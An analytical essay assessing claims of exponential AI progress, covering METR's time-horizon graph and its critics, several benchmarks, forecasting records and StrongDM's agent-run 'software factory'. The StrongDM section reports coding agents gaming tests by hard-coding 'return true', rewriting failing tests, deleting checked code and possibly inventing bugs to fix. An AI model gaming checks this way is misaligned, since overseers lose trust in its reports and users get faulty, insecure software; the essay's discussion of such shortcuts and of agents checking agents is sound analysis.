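In the update, AI did less well on work that needs judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, which its own researchers then scored, and to grade philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, and the models were worse than people at grading arguments. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests,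 up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These two results are hard to reconcile, unless a design could pass METR's bar without being worth using.

The gap probably exists because training works best where a computer can check the answer, which is also a reason Toner gave for expecting jaggedness to last. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. It may take months to learn whether a research question was a good choice, and even then people may disagree, which limits what a graph of software tasks can show about AI research.

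### How reliable are the hours?

One criticism is that METR's method makes steady exponential progress almost automatic. In *How to game the METR plot*, posted in December 2025, the LessWrong user shash42 argues that once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model needs to solve only one more task to continue the trend. The objection has some merit when there are few long tasks. The formula uses the logarithm of task length, so one extra success on a long task multiplies the estimated horizon rather than adding a few minutes to it. But this does not explain the speed of the trend. METR fits each model's curve without using the model's release date, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so the formula does not determine whether horizons double every seven months or every three years.

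The human times are another weak point. METR had no usable time for 29% of the tasks in the 2026 set, often because too few people had succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate. Cotra notes that these estimates are more common among the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models. METR also excludes the times of people who tried and failed, who were often more than half of those attempting long tasks. This probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, and so makes AI look weaker.

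In a reanalysis from 29 November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much this matters by varying the human times in several ways. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. Including failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. If METR did, the long tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and the doubling time itself would be wrong.

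Nguyen and Fithian mainly object to METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated the relationship from the data and found that it was close to METR's assumption except between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Their version was better than METR's at predicting results on tasks that had not been used to fit it.

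METR's recordings of its contractors may help explain the flat stretch. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A difference of a few minutes in how long these tasks took may therefore have little to do with how hard the work was.

The flat stretch mostly affects models from around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same curve, so the readings that impressed Mollick and Cotra hardly change. The finding is more worrying for future readings, because the old tasks stopped at about 30 hours and another flat or steep stretch could lie beyond that. A jump from 40 hours to 80 may mean much more or much less than a jump from 10 to 20.

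### Clean tasks, real work and the 50% mark

The most important criticism is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Kwa and colleagues raised this themselves and scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear goals, limited resources or a need to coordinate with others. The average score was 3.2 and none was above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. For tasks of the same length, each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. But improvement over time looked much the same for messy and tidy tasks. On tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025.

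One of the real problems from METR's own code required adding simple comments to ten files. A maintainer did it in under five minutes, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 never fully succeeded in about thirty tries between them. They knew the programming tools better than the contractors did but struggled with the wider context of the code, which the tidy tasks leave out. All three models are now obsolete, but knowing a field is still different from knowing a particular project.

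More recent figures from inside AI companies suggest that the gap is still wide. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam (2026), compares data from OpenAI and Google with estimates of how the same models would score on METR's graph. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as that at Google. Naam's other figures imply that the horizon on real work was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He also found that OpenAI's horizon on real work grew far more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend.

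Naam derived the long horizons in this comparison from an index that combines many benchmarks, not from METR's measurements, and he acknowledges that the index may not be the ideal measure. Some of the tasks that employees gave the models may also have been impossible, so no model could have completed them. Four months is also a short time to establish a growth rate. But these problems don't easily explain a gap of more than thirtyfold, and METR warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work. For an office worker deciding what to hand to an agent, the companies' figures are probably the better guide, though they are rougher.

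People also object to the 50% mark, since few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. METR replies that the doubling time is almost the same at a higher threshold. In the 2025 paper it was 207 days at 50% and 204 days at 80%. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. For some purposes, 50% is a sensible threshold. By Mollick's rule, giving an agent a 12-hour job with a 50% chance of success saves time if asking, waiting and checking take less than six hours. That assumes the person can tell when the agent has failed. The 80% horizon is more relevant where mistakes are serious or easy to miss, though an agent still fails one in five tasks of that length.

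### How far "exponential" holds

On METR's tasks, the horizon has grown from two seconds to about a working week since 2019, or roughly sixteen doublings. Exponential growth fits the data to March 2025 much better than a straight line does, and no later result shows a slowdown. If anything, growth has been faster than exponential. An exponential has a constant doubling time, but METR's estimate has fallen from seven months for the whole period to about four months for the years since 2024, and now to 3.6. Some of that fall may come from the change of tasks.

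How fast AI appears to improve also depends on the unit. Nguyen and Fithian gave each model an ability score in abstract units, and after rescaling, the scores matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly. One could therefore describe the same history as a fairly steady rise in ability, in which each equal step multiplies the horizon by the same factor. A tenfold longer horizon does not make a model ten times as capable in any other sense, though employers who pay by the hour have good reason to care about the horizon in hours.

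METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It reports similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and METR expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The measure barely works in some areas. Nguyen and Fithian note that the time a person needs was a poor guide to AI's success at understanding video and in a study of a broad range of office tasks.

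Mollick's "exponential" is therefore well supported for self-contained software tasks with checkable results, at least up to about a day's work. For longer tasks, it depends on one new set of tasks. For work that depends on judgment, METR's Matt Putz expects trends to remain hard to establish. The graph also cannot rule out the wall Mollick mentions, because growth that will later level off looks exponential at first.

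## Four other tests: science questions, professional work, hard exams and puzzles

Mollick expected some readers to distrust METR's graph, so he charted four other tests and wrote that most graphs of AI ability "have that same curve". All four are scored as percentages, which cannot grow exponentially for long, but one way of reading such scores supports much of the claim.

### GPQA: science questions that a search engine can't answer

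GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, has 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four possible answers. David Rein and colleagues released it in November 2023. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the human results. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34% right after searching the web for more than 30 minutes per question on average. People with or working toward a PhD in the field got 65%, or 74% excluding questions they later recognised as flawed.

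Mollick describes the human group as graduate students who score 34% outside their field and "70% or so" inside it. That is close, though some of the experts had doctorates. More importantly, he puts these figures next to an AI score of 94% on a different set of questions. His chart shows GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. Because Rein's team picked the questions by how people had answered them, those answers can't provide a fair human score for the subset. The 94% shows that models can answer almost all the questions experts can, but not that they beat experts by 24 points.

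GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when the test came out, and guessing would give 25%. By May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) described GPQA as "clearly saturated", so the price of an answer is now more informative than the score. Mollick's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026) reports that the AI usage cost of a correct answer has fallen from 30 cents to 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop.

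### GDPval: professional work

OpenAI built GDPval to test models on paid work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Each task is based on something a professional produced, often comes with reference files, and asks for a finished product such as a slide deck, a spreadsheet or a design file. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. For 220 of them, another expert in the same occupation compares a model's work with a human's without being told which is which. The model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties.

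An expert whose work went through the same process would score about 50%, or a little more because of ties. The best score in the 2025 paper, 47.6%, was therefore close to parity with experts, and the 82% in Mollick's essay is well above it. The top model in the 2025 paper was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which is some evidence that OpenAI did not design the test to favor its own products.

Mollick goes too far in calling the human experts "top-performing", because OpenAI did not measure how good they were compared with others in their occupations. The experts had at least four years' experience and 14 on average, had strong résumés, and had passed an interview and a quiz. The tasks are also tidier than most office work. Each request contains all the background the model needs, and none requires talking to colleagues or using a company's own software. When the researchers supplied less background,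 the models did worse.

### Humanity's Last Exam and Pencil Puzzle Bench

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam because models were already scoring over 90% on popular tests. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) presents the exam as the last closed-ended academic test of its kind. Its 2,500 questions have short or multiple-choice answers. Examples in the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026) include translating Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone and counting the paired tendons that one hummingbird bone supports.

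The organisers invited specialists of all kinds to write questions, not only the college professors Mollick credits. They offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*. They also rejected any question a leading model could already answer, as the University of Sydney explains. The first scores, between 2.7% and 8%, were low partly because of this filter, and some of the early rise may have come from new models failing on different questions than the old ones had.

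On Mollick's chart, no model had reached 40%. But Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports 48.4% for Google's Gemini 3 in early 2026, so the result seems to depend a good deal on the version and settings. The latest score, 54.0% for the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 in April, comes from Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam*. That page elsewhere puts the top model under 35%, so it is a rough guide at best. The exam has no human score for comparison, and no one person could be expert in all its subjects.

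The essay does not name its puzzle test. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a Substack critique of the essay, identifies it from the chart as Justin Waugh's Pencil Puzzle Bench. The test uses logic puzzles on a grid, such as nurikabe, where the solver shades cells, and slitherlink, where the solver draws a single loop that must not cross itself. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) explains that each puzzle has exactly one solution and that a program can check every move.

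The test compares models only with one another, not with people. Blockchain.News' *Pencil Puzzle Bench Results* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 56% of 300 puzzles of 20 types, the best score among the 51 models Waugh tested. GPT-5.4 had overtaken it by the time Mollick drew his chart.

### Do the graphs share a curve?

Mollick fitted an exponential curve to each test. The GDPval curve doubled every 237 days and stood at 87% on 5 March. The Substack critique calculates that it would have passed 100% around 21 April and had models matching experts an impossible 110% of the time by summer. The GPQA curve had already hit the ceiling, where the chart flattened it, and it ran above the actual scores of the last eight models. OpenAI's researchers had described progress on GDPval as "roughly linear". The critique argues that the graphs fit a logistic curve better, an S-shape that rises slowly,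 then quickly, then slowly again as it nears a limit. Mollick had written on X that "technically" he meant logistic improvement, but the essay leaves this out.

The critique is right about the curves but goes too far when it treats them as evidence against exponential improvement. A percentage score has to flatten near 100% however fast the model behind it is improving. Odds have no such ceiling. If a model answers a share *p* of the questions correctly, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), the number of right answers for each wrong one:

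- GPT-4's 39% on GPQA gives 0.39/0.61, or about 0.64.
- The 94% in Mollick's essay gives 0.94/0.06, or about 15.7.

The odds grew about 24.5-fold in the 28 months between the test's release and the essay. That is 4.6 doublings, or an average of one every six months. A model that started at 39% and doubled its odds every six months would then score 56%, 72%, 84%, 91% and 95%. The gains shrink from 17 points to 4, although the odds keep doubling at the same rate. On a graph of the logarithm of the odds (log-odds), the same scores form a straight line.

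METR's formula implies the same result, because β(log₂*h* − log₂*t*) is the log-odds of success. If the time horizon *h* doubles at regular intervals, the log-odds at any task length *t* rise in a straight line. A fixed set of tasks would then produce an S-shaped graph of scores even while the horizon grew exponentially, so the S-shape can't settle the argument.

Two data points can't show that progress on GPQA was steady between them, and log-odds are sensitive to small changes in score near the ceiling. On 198 questions, 94% means about 186 right and 12 wrong. Four more right answers would raise the odds by about half, so a few bad questions could distort the trend. Guessing matters less, and correcting for it would make the gain about 50-fold.

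The puzzle graph doesn't fit the pattern even in log-odds. According to the critique, the models on Mollick's chart stayed below 10% for years, then scores rose sharply within about a month when Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 came out. Going from 10% to 56% multiplies the odds by more than eleven. That jump came in late 2025, so this graph best supports Mollick's date for the new era, though not his smooth curve. Higher spending accounts for some of the jump. GPT-5.2 cost $5.07 per attempt at its highest setting, against $0.40 for the older o3. The critique suggests that much benchmark progress comes from spending more on each answer, but the price of a correct GPQA answer has fallen, so spending can't explain all of it.

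### What a high score can hide

Mollick acknowledges that all these tests have flaws. One is that some official answers are wrong. The filter for Humanity's Last Exam makes this worse because it lets in questions that models appear to fail, including ones where the model is right and the official answer is wrong. Even a perfect model would therefore probably score below 100%. GPQA Diamond should have fewer such questions, since two experts had to arrive at the official answer independently. On GDPval, human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so even a model that was clearly better than the experts would lose some comparisons.

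Models may also have seen the answers in training, especially for GPQA, which is three years old. Waugh's puzzles are safer because they come from puzz.link, where puzzles are shared as links, and people seldom publish the solutions. According to Blockchain.News' *Latest Analysis* (2026), Mollick wrote on the day of the essay that scores on several new tests, which AI companies had not specifically trained for, had followed much the same curve over the past year as scores on the old ones. If so, leaked answers can't explain most of the improvement.

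A single score also doesn't show whether a model would give the same answer tomorrow. NinjaHawk (2026), in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, put 2,336 questions from GPQA Diamond and several other tests to Claude Opus 5.5, four times each. The model got about 93% right on the first attempt. Its answers to about 97% of the questions were either always right or always wrong, so luck seems to play a small part on exam questions.

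### Humanity's First Exam

Models perform less consistently on easy questions. On 24 November 2026, Google released a test of such questions called Humanity's First Exam, a play on Humanity's Last Exam. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) argues that most benchmarks measure the hardest tasks a model can do and hide how often it fails at simple ones.

They began by collecting embarrassing AI mistakes that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. A question qualified only if it was simple to explain, needed no special knowledge, and would make a failure look absurd. At least one of five models from the first half of 2026 also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising. Another asks for the colour of the third letter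 of each word in a neon sign.

The final test has 544 questions in 20 categories. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the questions form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout. The researchers tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try and solved every family at least once. When they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and variations, they averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. Some of the cheaper, faster models did far worse, and one scored only 18.6% although it solved nearly every family at least once.

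The drop from 97% to 86% is about the size that arithmetic alone would produce, so it needn't be a sign of deeper instability. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its mistakes falling at random, will get four questions in a row right about 89% of the time. Errors can compound in the same way over the many steps of an agent's long job and ruin it.

About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these than with text. The frontier is therefore still jagged in the sense Mollick meant, and the paper cites his consulting experiment. The results fit less well with his review of Anthropic's newest model two weeks earlier, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, in which Mollick (2026) said that the jaggedness was "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". He may be nearly right about text, but the best models still make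 simple errors with pictures. The test exaggerates how often they do, since Google kept only questions that some model had already got wrong. Google also gave the models no tools, and an agent that could enlarge an image might do better.

Google doesn't think it has found all the weak spots. It is offering $50,000 in prizes to members of the public who find more, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026).

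### The otters

Mollick's own test is much less formal. For several years he has asked image generators for an "otter on a plane using wifi", and the essay shows the results improving from 2022 until they were nearly perfect in April 2025. He then moved on to video, using a model that ByteDance, the maker of TikTok, had not yet released in the US. He asked it for a documentary about what otters think of the Otter Test, and the first attempt had only one mistake, in pronunciation. That spring, in *Sign of the future*, he had a new image generator make a gallery of otters in the styles of Klimt, Rothko and others, and the first page of an academic paper about the test, with readable text.

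In October Mollick wrote that "The Otter Test has fallen". Unlike benchmark scores, the pictures let anyone see the improvement in seconds. But nobody scores them, Mollick is the only judge, and he made the task harder whenever models mastered it. The Substack critic asks how exponential improvement in the otter pictures would look different from linear improvement.

### The bet on further progress

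Mollick predicted that AI would keep improving but gave no numbers, so nobody can score his prediction exactly. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared some numerical forecasts by other people with 18 months of results. He found that the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and not by much.

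His clearest example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026, which was more than most forecasters expected. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In odds, the rise from 40% to 94% is about 23.5-fold. GPQA scores rose by slightly more than that between GPT-4 and Mollick's essay, but over 28 months rather than about nine.

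Researchers' forecasts about mathematics itself were further off. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median forecast of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

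He blames his misses partly on not fully appreciating that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. He had also thought that the faster progress since 2024 might slow to the old trend, but it didn't.

Todd chose which forecasts to review, and in 2025 he had publicly argued for taking rapid progress seriously, so he had some stake in the result. But he includes his own errors, such as a revenue forecast for 2026 that may prove too high. The results since March favour Mollick's bet, most clearly in mathematics and software. The forecasters did better on the economy, where Todd and most of the others had expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd found none.

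## StrongDM's software written and checked without human programmers

Mollick uses StrongDM as his example of an organisation that had already changed how it works. The company's products control who can use a firm's servers, databases and other systems. Its three-person AI team calls its process a software factory.

Justin McCarthy, StrongDM's co-founder and chief technology officer, started the team with Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan on 14 July 2025. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) sets out the team's two rules: people may not write code, and they may not review it. The rule against writing code began as a hunch, and the three put it in their charter in the team's first hour to see how far they could get without writing code themselves.

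They were building software to manage users' permissions across several connected services, where a fault could lock people out or let the wrong people in. But they were a small group inside a larger company, and other engineers there seem to have kept working in more familiar ways. In navan.dev's *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026), Chauhan recalls training colleagues, whose first question was always whether the method would work on the company's main codebase.

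McCarthy traces the idea to October 2024, when a revised version of Claude 3.5 came out. Before then, an agent working on a program for a long time would pile up mistakes until the program collapsed. Afterwards, long runs began to "compound correctness rather than error". There can be a threshold like this because fixes can introduce new faults. If each fix introduces *r* new faults on average, clearing one original fault takes 1/(1 − *r*) fixes, which is ten when *r* is 0.9 and two when it is 0.5. When *r* is above 1, the faults multiply. A modest improvement in the model can therefore determine whether an unattended agent ever finishes.

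This history complicates Mollick's date for the start of the new era, because the team had working demonstrations by October 2025, a month before the release of the models that most programmers credit with the change.

### From specification to finished product

The process has seven steps:

1. People describe the software they want. According to StrongDM's *The Principles*, this "seed" can be a full specification, a few sentences, a screenshot or an existing program.
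2. Coding agents write the software, each running in the same kind of loop as Claude Code or Codex.
3. The team prepares scenarios, which are stories of what a customer would do from start to finish. It often stores them where the coding agents can't see them.
4. Testing agents act out the scenarios, using simulated copies of the outside services that the software connects to.
5. A model judges whether each attempt would have satisfied the user. The share that would is the team's main measure, which it calls satisfaction.
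6. The results go back to the coding agents, which revise the software. The cycle repeats until the hidden scenarios pass and keep passing.
7. People review the finished product before it goes to customers.

Mollick is the source for the last step. McCarthy writes of agents that converge "without human review", and a post on StrongDM's blog describes a system that corrects itself with no humans in the loop. The three accounts are compatible if, as Mollick describes, people try out the product but never open the code.

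The simulated services impressed visitors most. The team copied six: the staff login service Okta, the work tracker Jira, the chat service Slack, and Google's Docs, Drive and Sheets. Willison (2026) explains in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* that the team gave an agent a service's public technical documentation and had it build an imitation. Taylor's method for making the copies accurate was to use the free code libraries that programmers already rely on to connect to each service. If a library works the same with the copy as with the original, the copy is accurate for at least the features that library uses.

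The copies let the team run thousands of scenarios an hour without paying for access or hitting the real services' limits. The team can also test failures that would be dangerous on a live system. McCarthy says programmers could always have built such copies but never proposed it because they knew their managers would refuse to pay.

### One feature, followed through

Suppose, for example, the team wants to let employees ask in Slack for access to a finance folder and get it for eight hours if their manager agrees. Someone writes a page describing this, including who counts as a manager and what should happen when the time runs out. Coding agents then build the feature.

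The hidden scenarios cover situations that the coding agents have not seen. In one, an analyst asks for access, the manager agrees, and the analyst opens the folder but can't open it the next morning. In another, an employee tries to approve their own request. In a third, the manager leaves the company while the analyst still has access. Testing agents play the analyst and the manager in the copy of Slack, then check in the copy of Google Drive who can open the folder.

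Suppose the first version restarts the eight hours whenever the analyst opens the folder, so access never ends for anyone who uses it daily. The morning-after scenario fails, and the coding agents receive a record of what happened. They change the timer, and the testing agents run every scenario again, since the fix may have broken something else. Once every scenario passes repeatedly, a person tries the feature and decides whether to release it, without seeing how the timer works.

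The real system ran on a larger scale. A November 2025 picture in Willison's account shows about nine simulated employees, who would soon need access to various systems, introducing themselves in the copy of Slack within 80 seconds.

### Why the coding agents can't see the tests

The team's first attempts, without tests, made little progress. When it added ordinary tests, the agents took shortcuts, such as writing "return true", which makes a piece of code return "yes" whatever the input. In the example, a test might check only that an analyst with approval can open the folder. Code that always returns "yes" passes that test and opens the folder to everyone. An agent that can edit the tests can take an even easier shortcut by rewriting a failing test to match the faulty code.

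Hidden scenarios make both tricks harder, because the agent can't edit them or write code tailored to them. McCarthy compares them to a holdout set, the data researchers keep out of a model's training to check whether it has learned something general. Willison compares them to hiring an outside team of testers, which is expensive but works well.

The hidden scenarios are only partly like a holdout set. Researchers don't use holdout data to improve a model, but the factory keeps revising the software until it passes the hidden scenarios. Over many rounds, the coding agents can fit the software to scenarios they have never read. The team would need to keep adding new scenarios to check whether this had happened.

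Satisfaction is an average, so a high score can also hide a serious failure. If one scenario in 200 fails every time and the others always succeed, satisfaction is 99.5%. That would be excellent for a feature that summarises documents, but not if the failure lets a dismissed employee keep access to the payroll. StrongDM's rule of continuing until the scenarios pass should catch such a case, but McCarthy doesn't say what score counts as a pass.

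### What $1,000 a day buys

McCarthy's rule of thumb is that a team's factory has "room for improvement" if the team hasn't spent at least $1,000 on tokens per engineer that day. Over 250 working days, this comes to $250,000 per engineer, or $750,000 for the team of three.

Mollick equates the amount with an engineer's salary, which is about right for a well-paid engineer in the United States. At that salary, the factory costs twice as much per person as ordinary programming, so it has to produce at least twice as much to break even. For an engineer who earns $125,000, it has to produce three times as much. By contrast, Microsoft's engineers merged about 24% more changes after they adopted agents. For an engineer who earns $250,000, a gain of that size would justify spending $60,000 a year on tokens, or $240 a day. StrongDM's spending therefore makes sense only if a factory raises output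 far more than the usual way of working with agents does. McCarthy doesn't compare the team's output with an ordinary team's.

Willison added a section on cost after first publishing his account, because he thought the subject deserved serious attention. If the method really adds $20,000 a month per engineer, he finds it "far less interesting", since only a company with very profitable products could afford it. His own $200-a-month subscription gives him plenty of room to experiment, but he doesn't run many testing agents day and night.

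Falling prices should make the same work cheaper, but a team that follows StrongDM's advice will run more tests and spend as much as before. The cost of a correct answer on the GPQA science test has dropped 750-fold, and if the price of the factory's work only halved every year, a $250,000 job would cost $62,500 two years later. However, McCarthy's rule is in dollars, and StrongDM's principles call tokens the fuel and recommend applying more of them.

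### What Willison and Shapiro saw

Willison visited in October 2025 with a small group of invited guests. The team, then three months old, showed them its coding agent, the copied services and a swarm of simulated testers working through scenarios. Willison (2026) first described the visit in *The Five Levels*, without naming the company. He found the results very convincing and noted that some of the team had more than 20 years' experience with systems that had to be highly reliable. He also said security software was the last thing he would have expected anyone to build from unreviewed AI code. His account is good evidence that the factory existed and ran, but a demonstration can't show how well the software worked for customers.

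The entrepreneur Dan Shapiro, whom Mollick also cites as an outside observer, supplied the vocabulary. In *The Five Levels*, published in January 2026, he wrote that he had watched dozens of companies struggle to put AI to work on code, and that all had moved through the same stages. He borrowed the scheme from the US government's levels of driving automation. There are really six, because he starts at zero:

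- Level 0 is "spicy autocomplete", where the model suggests snippets of code.
- Level 1 is a coding intern, which writes unimportant pieces that a person reviews in full.
- Level 2 is a junior developer, which works alongside a person who still reads every line.
- At level 3, AI writes most of the code and the person becomes a full-time reviewer.
- At level 4, the person acts as a manager who works on specifications and plans while agents do the work.
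- Level 5 is the dark factory, "a black box that turns specs into software".

The last name comes from a factory run by the robot maker Fanuc, where the lights can stay off because robots don't need to see. Mollick's phrase about "managing AIs" describes level 4. StrongDM's team had gone a step further because they spent their time designing the system that checks the agents' work. Shapiro knew of only a handful of people at level 5, all in teams of fewer than five. He called their work "nearly unbelievable" and thought it was probably the future, but a few small teams that chose the method themselves are weak evidence for that forecast.

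### Can agents check agents?

Willison said the most consequential question in software development is how anyone can prove that a program works when agents have written both the program and its tests. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026), published two days after McCarthy's account, argues that such proof may not be possible. Testing works because the tester makes different assumptions and mistakes from the programmer. When similar models do both jobs, they may miss the same errors, however many scenarios they run.

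Repeated rounds can hide the problem. If the software fails in 10% of attempts and the model acting as judge notices only half of the failures, the first score is 95%. The coding agents then fix every failure the judge noticed, and the score rises to 100%. The software still fails in about 5% of attempts, but nothing in the process reveals the remaining faults.

StrongDM has partial answers. The Stanford essay goes too far in saying that no human wrote the tests, because the team chooses and shapes the scenarios according to people's expectations. The copied services also provide some evidence that doesn't depend on a model's opinion, such as whether a simulated employee can open a folder. The builder and the judge can also be different models, and StrongDM's *Factory* mentions a regular "weather report" on which models the team is using and for what. Still, models from different companies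 learn from much of the same text, so switching models may not remove every shared mistake.

Chauhan advises never taking an agent's word that it has fixed something. He wants each change to come with proof that the fault existed beforehand and is gone afterwards, plus a note of anything still uncertain. He also thinks agents must be free to conclude that nothing needs doing, because an agent told to fix a bug that doesn't exist may otherwise invent one and repair it. He admits that the checks can fail. A test may look for the wrong thing, an agent may learn to satisfy the checks instead of the customer, and the copied services may gradually stop matching the originals.

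Security is harder to test than ordinary behaviour. A scenario describes what a customer does, but an attacker looks for something nobody thought to describe, so a program can pass every scenario and still have a security hole. StrongDM lists "adversarial use", meaning deliberate attempts to misuse the software, among the things a factory should feed into its tests. This helps to the extent that the attacking agents try what real attackers would.

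Defect figures would help settle this, but McCarthy doesn't report how many faults customers found or how that number compares with software reviewed by people. The Stanford essay has no such figures either, and it concedes that the factory's code "may very well be better" than human code. Agents still sometimes pass a check by deleting the code it covers, so the shortcuts McCarthy's team ran into in 2025 remain a problem.

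Human review doesn't guarantee clean code either. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Willison (2026) quotes him in November as saying that the project fixed just over 200 bugs in just over three weeks. A fair test would compare the faults in the factory's software with those in human-reviewed software of the same kind.

### Who answers for the code, and who can copy it

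The Stanford essay asks whether the engineers, the maker of the model or the seller should be liable if an access system fails because of an error that no human saw. If a customer asks how the software was made, the seller could truthfully describe the agents and satisfaction scores, but there is no industry standard for what score is enough. Contracts still carry the "as is" disclaimers that companies wrote for software made by people. The essay suggests that a confident company might instead offer a warranty tied to its satisfaction scores or to the accuracy of its copied services. It reports no known examples of such a warranty and suggests that insurers would have no way to price the risk.

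The engineer Addy Osmani says a person should still own what a company releases. Osmani wants factories to build in some human taste and give that owner evidence that the work is right. Chauhan agrees that people are "still on the hook for what ships". Having an owner settles whom to blame more easily than who could repair the damage. The greatest concern in the essay is that when such software fails, nobody will know why, because the people in charge will have stopped reading code years earlier.

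Competitors also pose a threat. If agents can build software from a description, a competitor's agents can copy it from the outside, and Willison thought they might need only a few hours to clone a company's newest features. StrongDM's own imitations of Okta and Slack are examples of such copying. The team gave away the design of its coding agent, Attractor, as three documents with no code, for readers to give to an agent of their choice.

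Copying a program once is easier than keeping up with it, though. Stenberg made his remark about bugs in response to AI agents' conversions of curl, which turned 185,000 lines of C code into 340,000 lines of Rust. None of the conversions included the 200 or so fixes that the original had gained in the meantime, and he expected another 200 within a month. A rival could pay for agents to copy those changes too, but its version would still be slightly behind.

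### The sale of StrongDM and the factories that followed

On 5 March, a week before Mollick's essay, the security company Delinea announced that it had completed its purchase of StrongDM (Ordman, 2026, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*). Delinea said it bought StrongDM to control what AI agents can reach inside companies, so the sale is little evidence of whether the factory worked.

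Delinea has found a use for at least one product on the team's own list, an identity system called StrongDM ID. It is part of an arrangement that Yubico (2026), a maker of hardware security keys, announced with Delinea on 19 March. The arrangement lets a company prove that a particular person authorised what an agent did, and the announcement lists software factories as a use. This partly answers the objection about responsibility, but it doesn't show that the code behind an approved action is sound.

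Other companies have taken up the idea, mostly in milder forms. Will Larson of the credit-card company Imprint, who attributes the term to McCarthy, describes his version in *Trying the Software factory pattern* (2026). An agent first checks whether a project has written goals and a way to measure progress toward them, and helps create whatever is missing. It then adds tasks, works on any that aren't blocked, and asks people for reviews or clarification. Larson found that this forced him to write down goals he had been keeping in his head. *Escaping the No-Code Platform by Building a Software Factory* (Cate, 2026) describes how Twill, a hiring marketplace with one full-time engineer, built a factory to help it move off a no-code platform (a tool for making software without programming).

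Mechanical Orchard's *The Software Dark Factory* keeps both of StrongDM's rules and applies them to replacing companies' old systems. This work may suit the method unusually well, because the old system can show what the new one should do without relying on an agent's opinion. Mechanical Orchard sells this service, so it has a commercial reason to express confidence in it. According to Pacheco's *Software Factory* (2026), factories handle 20–30% of proposed code changes at Warp, which makes tools for programmers.

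By November, Software Engineering Daily's *Steve Yegge on Building Software Factories* (2026) was describing a growing number of engineers who run what they call factories. But people use the word for many arrangements, most of which keep human reviewers. Infrastructure as Code (2026) reports that participants at a July gathering of software experts were still arguing about whether a factory with no human in the loop "is real yet".

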